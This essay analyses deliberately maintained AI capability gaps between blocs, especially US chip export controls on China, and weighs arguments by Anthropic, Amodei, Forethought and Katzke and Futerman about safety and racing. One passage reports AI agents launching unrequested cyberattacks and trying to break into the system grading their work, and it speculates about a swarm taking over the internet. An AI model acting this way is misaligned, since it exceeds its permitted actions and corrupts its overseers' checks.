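# Deliberately maintained capability gaps between blocs and the safety incentives of excluded states

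## What a maintained capability gap is, and the question it raises

A capability gap is the difference between what two sides can do with a technology. Analysts measure it in time (how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level), in performance on the same tests, or in resources such as computing power. A gap is maintained when the leading side preserves it by policy, for example by refusing to sell its rival the machines or materials the rival needs. States have maintained gaps in weapons and industrial technology for decades. Since 2022 the United States has tried to maintain one in artificial intelligence (AI) by restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

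Suppose a group of states, the leading coalition, shares the most advanced AI among its members and is a year or two ahead of its rival. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American company that makes the Claude models, sets a lead of 12 to 24 months as the goal. Suppose also that the coalition can keep the rival behind by withholding chips, and that the rival, the excluded state, goes on building AI with what it has. What will each side do about safety? The coalition could use part of its lead for slower, more careful work, or it could continue at full speed and widen the lead. The excluded state could accept second place and copy the coalition's precautions, or it could drop precautions to catch up.

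### Safety margins and racing

A leader's safety margin is the time or capability it can give up for caution and still stay ahead. The margin depends on how the rival reacts as well as on the size of the lead. If a leader is 18 months ahead of a follower advancing at the same speed and stops completely, the follower catches up in 18 months. If the leader instead continues at half speed, the follower needs 36 months, or 24 if it reacts by working a quarter faster.

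Writers disagree about how much of a lead safety measures would use up. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. On those figures, a country with even a modest lead could easily meet the demands and stay ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, proposes a kind of caution that would use up more of the lead. He calls it "pacing", which means deliberately developing the most advanced AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. He hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

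Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If the lead is under a year, a year's halt would use it up. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), a note by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, extends this reasoning to conclude that if advanced AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can slow down only if China does too. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, replies that people who worry about China winning misjudge its capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles. A government's belief about its lead matters as much as the lead itself, since a government that underestimates its lead is unlikely to give up any of it for caution.

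Racing means developing a technology faster, and with less care, than a state would choose if it had no rival. A government that hurries only for the sake of medical cures or economic growth is not racing in this sense. Anthropic expects the pressure to race to be worst when the contest is close, with companies on both sides releasing models without prudent testing and governments hesitating to regulate for fear of falling behind. Companies inside the leading coalition also compete with one another. Amodei warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", and a lead over China does not end that race. The pacing plan therefore has a separate step in which companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits.

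### Progress at home and denial abroad

A bloc can widen its lead by moving faster or by holding its rival back. In AI, both happen through compute, the specialised chips and processing power that developers need to train and run models. Anthropic attributes the democracies' lead in compute to decades of engineering by chip firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and to American export controls that keep the resulting technology from Chinese companies.

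Policies that speed up a country's own progress don't take anything away from other countries. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) recommended several such policies: quicker permits for data centres' power supply, incentives for American companies to release open models, and more compute for university researchers. Chan also supported the selective use of export controls, but told the committee that export controls had spurred China to build its own chip industry.

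A rival has a grievance only if the gap comes from denial. If others invent faster, it can try to do the same. But a state that cannot buy the chips it needs knows which government made that decision, and has a reason to get around it, retaliate, or demand its reversal. In practice, denial and faster invention both contribute to a lead. Anthropic argues that a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and so find better methods. A gap that began with withheld chips will therefore later look like a gap in skill, though the excluded state will probably still remember how it began.

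A technology denial regime is a set of coordinated rules under which suppliers withhold a technology from named states. Suppliers must coordinate because a buyer refused by one can go to another. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran such a regime against the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for policy on China, describes Washington as again trying to deny advanced technologies to a rival superpower. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the approach a "high fence around a small yard", meaning strict controls on a few militarily relevant technologies and open trade in the rest.

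Denial also varies in degree. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* contrasts the Biden administration's aim of the largest possible compute advantage with the aim of a fixed, favourable one. Under the second approach, the United States would peg the quality of the chips it exports to that of the chips China can make. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* draws a similar line between "freeze-in-place" controls, where the limit stays fixed while the leader's technology advances, and "sliding scale" controls, where the limit rises over time and the buyer follows some distance behind. A sliding scale withholds less, but it also keeps the buyer behind by design, so the excluded state might not resent it less.

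A lead can alarm a rival even if it owes nothing to denial. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond, even if neither side intends harm. This problem arises with deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. Anthropic counts an "overwhelming AI advantage" as a deterrent to aggression, but Beijing could see the same advantage as a means of coercion. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that democracies need enough capability to deter attack, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and what a lead in AI consists of: which capabilities, by how much and for how long.

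### Permanent, temporary and conditional gaps

How long a gap should last is a separate matter from how large it should be, and the proposals often blur it.

A permanent gap is one that the leader means to keep indefinitely, whatever the rival does. Few people ask for this explicitly. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* comes close. It calls for "growing and maintaining an American advantage" by prohibiting all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it cites economic competitiveness and national security, which are both lasting needs.

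Most advocates in AI want something narrower, a gap that lasts through a critical period while the technology is at its most dangerous and the methods for controlling it are immature. Anthropic asks for a "near-term lead", but in the same paper it also speaks of locking the lead in, imagines it still growing in 2028, and calls the eventual result "a durable lead in AI itself". It rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and describes an ongoing contest for advantage. This fits poorly with a critical period, which needs an end that both sides can recognise. Without one, the excluded state has little reason to believe that its exclusion is temporary.

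A temporary lead might also become permanent for a technical reason. Companies already use AI to help build the next generation of AI. In the full form of this process, called recursive self-improvement, models would create their successors without human help. According to Rhodium Group, the fundamental question in the American debate is whether reaching that point would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or have gradual effects. If the lead would be decisive, being a year ahead at that point could make the gap permanent, even if a government had promised it would be temporary.

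In a conditional gap, the leader offers to give up its advantage, or to stop enlarging it, once the rival takes a specific step, such as joining a mutually verifiable agreement to slow down. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, start from the claim that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to throttle trade to obtain a mutual deal. Denial is then a bargaining tool, and it works only if the rival believes it will eventually stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, takes a position between the temporary and the conditional design. He argues that the United States should seek coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", so China would still not get the chips if it reached a safety agreement.

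At first, an excluded state cannot tell these designs apart, because each denies it the same chips. The designs differ in whether waiting or cooperating would end the denial, and the excluded state can rely only on what the coalition says about this.

### A gap in law: Israel's qualitative military edge

American law provides for a capability gap with no end date. Section 201 of the *Naval Vessel Transfer Act of 2008*, which became law on 15 October 2008, protects Israel's "qualitative military edge" over its potential enemies. Congress defined the edge as the "ability to counter and defeat any credible conventional military threat" from any state, possible coalition of states or non-state actor, with minimal damage and casualties to Israel. Israel must be able to do this through superior military means in sufficient quantity, including weapons and command, communication, intelligence and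 surveillance systems that are technically better than those of its opponents.

The law also requires the president to assess the edge continually, in a way that allows comparison over time, and to use the assessment when the government reviews arms sales to the Middle East. The 2008 text requires a report to Congress every four years. When the government certifies a proposed sale to any country in the region other than Israel, it must include a determination that the sale will not adversely affect Israel's edge. Congress amended the provision in December 2014, according to the US Code notes on govinfo.

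In September 2026 the State Department approved a possible sale of 48 F-35 stealth fighters to Saudi Arabia for an estimated $24.3 billion, according to Ynet's *US approves potential $24.3 billion sale of 48 F-35s to Saudi Arabia* (2026). Israel is currently the only country in the Middle East that flies the aircraft. The department said the sale would not alter the region's military balance. Israel responded by seeking new American weapons in return, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel seeks 'compensation' from US for Saudi F-35 deal*. If Israel gets them, both countries will be better armed and a gap between them will remain, as with the sliding scale for chips.

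The comparison with AI has limits. The United States is an outside supplier that keeps one customer ahead of others, and it controls only its own exports. A leading AI coalition would be guarding its own lead against a large power that builds the technology itself. The 2008 law is also meant only to protect Israel from attack, and it doesn't address how carefully anyone develops weapons.

### Harm to everyone and harm to the other side

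Advocates of an AI lead hope it will protect them from the technology itself as well as from a rival, but a lead affects these two dangers differently.

The first danger is that one side harms the other through cyberattack, military defeat or coercion. Anthropic gives its own Claude Mythos Preview as an example, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to penetrate critical American infrastructure. A lead directly helps protect the leader against this kind of harm, but the excluded state may lose whatever safety the leader gains.

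Accidents, loss of control and proliferation are different, because they can hurt everyone, including the side that caused them. Amodei points to an incident in 2026 in which a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to break into the system that was grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Such a network would spread across borders. A lead therefore protects the leader from its own accidents only if the leader uses the time to prevent them, and it gives no direct protection from an accident in the excluded state.

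Open-weight models add a proliferation problem, because anyone can download their parameters, run them and alter them, including by removing their safeguards. Chinese laboratories have released many of their models in this form. Anthropic treats this as a reason to keep those laboratories further behind, though it also observes that they seem to be moving towards keeping their best models private. Chan describes a problem that a lead does not solve, which is that a skilled attacker could split a task between American and Chinese models so that no single company sees enough to become suspicious. Companies on both sides would have to share information to catch this.

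Rivals can talk about harms that threaten them both. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argued that talks could help the two governments keep human control over AI despite their competition. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. The United States kept its export controls in place, so it is now discussing common dangers with a state to which it denies the technology.

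### Where the positions part

Some people think a secure lead makes development safer, others think excluding states makes racing worse, and still others think the best use of a lead is to trade it for an agreement. They disagree partly about how far to trust either government, but much of the dispute is about facts.

Accounts disagree about what leaders do with their lead and how states that are behind respond. A leader that is 18 months ahead has time for more testing, but it can also use that time to get further ahead. Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 includes both "breathing room" and a growing lead. A state that is far behind may take risks because it has less to lose, or it may stop trying to catch up because it sees that no risk would be enough to close the gap.

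It is also unclear whether anyone can maintain the gap. Rhodium Group estimates that with robust enforcement of controls, the United States would have 5 to 17 times as much compute as China in 2030. The range reflects uncertainty about how many chips China will make domestically, which American policy can influence but not determine.

Whether the excluded state would accept its position matters most for the permanent design. Goldstein and Salib are sure that China would not, and if they are right, China will continually try to close or sabotage a maintained gap. The last dispute is whether exclusion makes the excluded state's own technology less safe. Having fewer chips may make its systems weaker and therefore less dangerous. But a state denied chips may also work in greater secrecy, lose contact with foreign safety researchers, and use its scarce compute to catch up before using any for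 testing.

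## The case that a secure lead makes development safer

People who want a secure lead usually begin with the dangers of a close race. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". He feared that closely matched democratic and authoritarian competitors would rush through the period when AI speeds up its own development, each dropping its precautions in case the other got there first. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, asked Dario Amodei how someone who had warned about racing came to support export controls. He answered that the two views "aren't really opposed", because he was worried about a race in which the United States and China were equally matched.

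According to this argument, a close race pushes companies to skip tests and governments to avoid regulating. If one side is a year or two ahead, a few months of testing no longer decide who wins, so its companies and government are under less pressure. The leader uses the time to study its models and strengthen their safeguards. It also has technology that the rival wants, which gives it influence over how the rival develops AI. The argument fails if the leader doesn't use the extra time for safety, or if the rival's added recklessness outweighs the leader's added care.

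### From entente to coalition

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain, build AI quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. They would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer to share AI's benefits with any country that supported them. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the benefits too. He presented the entente mainly as a way to protect democracy.

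Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) develops the idea in more detail. Members of the coalition would share chips and equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would also agree on rules for the risks of cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. Shared rules would help safety because a company could not escape strict testing by moving to a laxer member state. The coalition would start with democracies and later admit other countries willing to meet its standards. Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join, and wants it to be clear to countries what they would lose by staying out.

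Both versions therefore give the excluded state a way to join. But members of the 2026 coalition would have to reject AI-powered repression and accept legal limits on how governments use AI against their own citizens. For China, that would mean changing how the Communist Party rules, a much larger concession than testing its models more carefully. Amodei also writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. A gap of that size would give the coalition military dominance as well as time for testing, and China would have to plan for both.

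### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 paper makes the argument with specific dates and quantities. The company expects AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028, and it describes two scenarios for that year.

In the favourable scenario, Washington has tightened its export controls and paid for proper enforcement against smuggling. Chinese companies find it harder to rent restricted chips in foreign data centres and to "distil" American models, which means training imitations on their answers. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, so when American laboratories make a major advance in 2028, China does not match it until 2029 or 2030. The lead makes the United States a more attractive partner, new partners enlarge the market for American AI, and the best researchers go where the most advanced work is. These advantages give Washington more leverage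 over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

In the unfavourable version, Washington leaves the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI in its economy and armed forces faster than the United States does. Its hackers gain further access to critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, and use them to run Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones and good enough for most customers.

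The two scenarios differ mostly in who holds power. In the favourable one, Anthropic says the lead gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for AI, but it does not describe any American company slowing down. In the unfavourable one, the harm comes from Chinese hacking and influence, and Anthropic does not mention an accident with an untested model. It makes the safety argument in a separate passage about neck-and-neck competition. The paper therefore explains more clearly why a close race is dangerous than how a leader would become more careful.

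Anthropic also claims that talks with China about AI safety go best when the United States has "a large capabilities advantage". The claim is plausible because a rival that is far behind has more to gain from an agreement that includes access to technology. But Anthropic offers no example of a state that became more willing to accept limits as it fell further behind. None of its three policy recommendations (closing loopholes, stopping distillation and promoting American AI exports) includes anything Washington would offer Beijing in such talks.

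The timetable has also moved. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter issue that disputes seven assumptions in the paper, notes that Amodei published an earlier version of the two scenarios in January 2025. In that version, AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027. A change of about a year is small for a forecast of this kind, but it matters more to a state that the coalition has asked to wait until the critical period is over.

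### Amodei's plan for using the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei explains how a leader could use its time. He thinks a slowdown made little sense when people first called for one in 2023, because models then could not deceive, plan or attack computer systems well enough for researchers to learn much from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that matter, so researchers can now study the problem directly. He believes the extra year or two he hopes to gain could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

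His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
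2. Companies in democratic countries coordinate their standards and speed limits. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Amodei argues, as Bauschard reports, that democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because those projects could overtake them if they slowed any further. In the same essay, he therefore asks Washington to hold China back. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he wants no sales of powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and action against smuggling and against the use of data centres abroad. Amodei also wants a crackdown on distillation. The Chinese state newspaper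 Global Times, in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), quotes his prediction that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period in which he expects AI to matter most to geopolitics. China's Foreign Ministry criticised his call within days, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

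Denial could give the leader more time for safety work. Suppose that the United States is six months ahead and that controls halve China's rate of progress for two years. If American companies continue at full speed, their lead grows to 18 months. If they also slow to half speed, the lead stays at six months and they spread one year's progress over two years. Only the slower pace gives safety researchers more time before each advance.

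In November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would require some of this slowing. A company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time these measures would gain, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where Lifland works. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Lifland describes these estimates as highly uncertain.

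Delays of that length would roughly fit within the several-month lead that Anthropic thinks the United States already has, so they do not require a lead of 12 to 24 months. Lifland, however, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead the United States has, and so would probably require an agreement with China. A wider gap therefore helps most if safety research needs about one or two more years. Amodei believes it does, but no one has a reliable way to measure how much time the research needs.

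### Forethought's argument that the United States can afford to slow down

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, measures the lead in chips instead of months and finds much more room for caution. Parrack wrote the analysis for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and examines whether American national security allows it. This pacing would slow only research, for example by capping the compute that laboratories use for it, while companies keep deploying existing models.

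Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Extra compute lets a laboratory run more AI researchers and more experiments, but some experiments depend on the results of others, so progress grows more slowly than compute. If both sides' models are equally good, Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. This is close to what we would expect if research speed grew with the square root of compute.

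On these figures, the American laboratory could match its rival's speed with less than a third of its compute and use the rest for safety and security. If it used twice as much compute for research as its rival, it would move about 1.4 times as fast and still have over 40% left. It could also pause until a six-month lead was gone and, after half a year back at full speed, be more than five months ahead again. Amodei's limit, that democracies can slow only by the length of their lead, would then be too strict, because the leader could regain the time it gave up.

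The American advantage is larger when it comes to running finished models. If China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and each puts half a unit into research, the United States has 8.5 units left for its economy and armed forces and China has half a unit, a ratio of 17 to 1. Parrack argues that even if Chinese models became as good as American ones, the United States could run about nine times as many and could put several AI defenders against every AI attacker. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had made a similar case in November 2025, based on a tenfold advantage.

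Parrack adds that careful development might not be slower. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A steadier pace might have avoided some of those losses. Slowing down would also give laboratories time to protect themselves against spies. If a foreign government can steal a model's parameters, it can remove most of the American lead overnight, however large.

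Parrack considers three objections:

- China might pool its compute while American companies cannot. The figures show why this matters. If the largest Chinese laboratory has less than two-sevenths of the country's AI compute, then a single project using all of it would have more than the leading American laboratory. The United States could respond by pooling too, but its companies are competitors, and the law limits how far they can cooperate.
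- Export controls might fail while the United States is going slowly. The compute advantage would then shrink just when the country had used up part of its lead in research. Washington would probably have some warning, because large numbers of chips are easier to track than new research methods, though smuggling and rented data centres make any count less reliable.
- The United States might misjudge its position and let China pull ahead by accident. Having nine times the compute is strong protection if Chinese models become equal to American ones. It is weaker protection if they become much better, since many copies of an inferior model may not make up for the difference.

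The analysis makes a strong case that the leader can be cautious without losing its advantage, but only while the gap in compute lasts. It also implies that the leader needs to maintain its lead in compute rather than in model quality. American companies could let Chinese models catch up, provided that China still had far fewer chips to run them on. Chinese leaders might not find that reassuring, since they would have good AI but could run far less of it than the United States.

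### Commercial interest

AI companies stand to gain from this argument. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that Anthropic faces growing competition from Chinese open-source models and that Amodei wants restrictions on China to protect the company's advantage.

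Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its commercial lead, to stay true to its mission. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said the company refuses to serve businesses majority-owned by Chinese companies anywhere in the world. Anthropic loses sales as a result, but it also keeps its models away from competitors who might copy them. The company's interest is a good reason to check its estimates against those of outsiders, but it does not make the argument wrong. Parrack, writing for an organisation that sells no AI models, also concludes that the American lead can allow developers to be more cautious.

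### What the advocates assume about each side

Most of the argument's premises are about the leader. For the argument to hold, the leader's companies must slow down once no foreign rival is close, even though they still compete with one another. Its government must allow or require this, and the extra time must produce safer models. Advocates discuss all of these premises and have begun to act on some. Anthropic has started working with outside evaluators, and Amodei says that a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

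There are also signs against them. President Trump called the campaign for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, 2026). ABC News reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

The argument also depends on several claims about the excluded state. One is that denying it chips would hold it back, which Anthropic defends at length. Another is that it is a less careful developer than the leader, and Anthropic cites the weaker safety testing of Chinese laboratories as evidence. The claim that China would bargain more readily from far behind gets a few sentences. The advocates say least about whether exclusion would make China take greater risks.

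Anthropic considers that China might react to the controls by building its own chips faster or by finding methods that need less compute. Both concern how soon China could catch up. Anthropic says that companies in both countries feel more pressure to skip testing when the race is close, which suggests that Chinese companies would feel less pressure if they were far behind. But Anthropic does not describe how Chinese companies test their models, or whether they have become more careful, in the scenario where they are 12 to 24 months behind.

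This omission affects the leader's safety too. Amodei expects Chinese projects to "run the alignment risks" (the risks of building AI that does not do what its makers intend) that American companies are working to prevent. If he is right, a lead delays those risks by a year or two. It reduces them only if the leader uses the time to develop safety methods that Chinese laboratories then adopt, or defences that work when a Chinese system goes wrong. Amodei has some hope of both, arguing that companies copy good safety methods once someone publishes them and that well-built AI will be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. But a laboratory short of chips may have little compute to spare, even for a published safety method.

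## The case that exclusion makes racing worse

Opponents of a maintained gap start with how the excluded state will behave, a question that advocates mostly leave aside. They argue that a government hurries more and trusts less once it learns that a rival coalition plans to keep it behind. The coalition would then gain time for its own safety work, but AI developed elsewhere would be more dangerous. Some critics also expect the policy to weaken caution inside the coalition, because politicians who present AI as a contest with China find it hard to defend rules that slow their own companies.

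### How exclusion could change a state's behaviour

Advocates of an AI lead describe a much worse fate for the loser than the lost money and prestige that come with second place in most technologies. Amodei's comparison of medieval swordsmen with Marines implies that a state three years behind could not defend itself, and a government that believes this may take large risks to avoid falling behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

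However, China's nuclear weapons could protect it from conquest even if its AI were poor. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI could attack. If Chinese leaders trust their deterrent, a lag in AI is a serious disadvantage but does not threaten the state's existence, so they have less reason to gamble.

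Denying a country technology can also align its companies' interests with its government's. A Chinese AI company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to use worse domestic ones, even if Beijing would like it to. Once Washington bans the sale, the company needs domestic chips too, and its orders help fund the programme the government wanted. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo's 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, points to Huawei's effort to rebuild the entire Chinese chip supply chain. In April 2025 Xi Jinping urged Communist Party officials to master high-end chips and basic software, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

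But in 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. The main American controls date from October 2022, so they cannot have created that goal, though they may have made companies more willing to pay for it. A national chip programme also doesn't have to produce careless AI, because a state could make its own chips and still test its models thoroughly.

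Safety proposals also become harder to believe when they come from the country blocking the chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing is, if Washington wants help with safety while it restricts China's compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" People in China who argue for caution may also find it harder to persuade others at home. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the new American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made the case for safety guardrails very hard to argue in China. Triolo adds that American blacklists make it difficult for some Chinese AI organisations to attend international conferences.

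A single remark at a meeting is weak evidence, and the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on superintelligence while the controls stayed in force. Distrust did not stop Beijing from agreeing to talk, but it could still limit what Beijing will accept in the talks.

An excluded state also has more to hide. It may be using smuggled chips or renting restricted ones abroad, and it will not want a rival to know how advanced its AI is or where its most important data centres are. Foreign researchers then cannot check how it tests its models. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to lead to such secrecy, which makes joint safety research harder and cuts off public debate about the risks.

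So far Chinese laboratories have been more open than this argument predicts. They have kept releasing open-weight models while the controls have been in place, and Global Times puts total downloads at more than 10 billion. Anyone can test those models, although testing reveals little about how a developer trained them or what it runs internally. Leading American laboratories, which nobody has excluded, keep their best models closed, so secrecy has commercial causes too.

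### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the argument more systematically in *The Manhattan Trap*. They address people who want an American crash programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Supporters assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and argue that they imply racing is a mistake.

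The advantage is decisive only if superintelligence can overcome nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed rival that sees the programme nearing success therefore faces the end of its security, and may prefer a limited attack on data centres or chip factories to waiting. Losing control of the AI would also be catastrophic, since a system that can defeat the world's armies can defeat its owner's army. Loss of control is also more likely, because the advantage is decisive only if AI improves too fast for rivals to catch up, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. Even if the system obeys, the few people who command it could overpower their own country's courts and legislature, so an American victory could end the democracy that the programme's supporters want to defend.

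Katzke and Futerman see only three conditions under which a state could race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals do not grasp what superintelligence would mean. In that case they are not racing to build it, and the reason for the crash programme disappears.
- It hides the programme. This is unlikely to work, because data centres, electricity use and chip orders are visible.
- Its rivals believe that they might win and so prefer to keep racing. They will believe this only if the contest is close, and a close contest leaves no time for caution.

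Advocates of a maintained gap want a lead long enough to allow careful work, which conflicts with the need for a close contest. A rival that far behind knows that it is losing and has less reason to wait. Espionage creates a similar problem, since the lead shrinks if China can steal the research and an attack becomes more attractive if it cannot.

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game from *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024), in which players acted as governments and AI companies. Strong safety efforts frequently failed in the final stage because a state that was behind started a conflict to stop its rival from becoming permanently dominant. The players also portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, and the companies as less responsible than either government. These results show what players find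 plausible, which is weaker evidence than what governments have done. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing themselves, doubt that either China or the United States would readily attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail, and the target would have nuclear weapons.

Katzke and Futerman's more hopeful claim is that the two countries face a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. They illustrate this with scores in which a higher number is a better outcome:

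| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 for each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 for each |

(The paper's own table prints the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which contradicts its explanation.)

With these scores, the United States needs only a little trust that China will hold back for holding back to be its own better choice. Let p be the chance that China holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p to the United States on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

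But the result depends heavily on the scores. If winning alone is worth more than 10, the United States does better by racing whatever China does, and the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Someone like Aschenbrenner, who thinks a leader with enough time could get safety right, might well score victory that high. If China expects defeat to mean permanent American military dominance and scores it at −20 instead of 0, it would need to be about 72% sure of American restraint before it held back. The more a coalition makes an excluded state fear being left behind, the more proof of restraint that state will want before it agrees to slow down.

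Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is the rational choice. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. The United States goes ahead because building carries a 10% risk of disaster, compared with 20% for holding back. An agreement that brought the chance of China building it below 10% would reverse the decision.

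This argument applies to export controls only once the excluded state believes that the gap will end in a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman treat the general technological advantage that Washington seeks as a separate policy, which need not include a race to superintelligence. If AI adds to military power gradually, they expect other states to keep up well enough, and the argument does not apply to a lead of that kind. They also think a leader that pulled away slowly would give its rivals plenty of time to see the danger and act.

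Their three conditions also leave out the possibility, on which Amodei's plan relies, that the rival accepts the leader's terms because it finds them tolerable. Rendall and colleagues doubt this. They object that Aschenbrenner's version of the plan needs China to let the United States reach superintelligence without interference. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting American safety rules, or disarm China and overthrow its government without unbearable losses. It would also have to care about safety rules in the first place, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

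### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Amodei published his essay on pacing on 12 September 2026, and China's Foreign Ministry responded two days later. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper AI governance and serve no one, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development.

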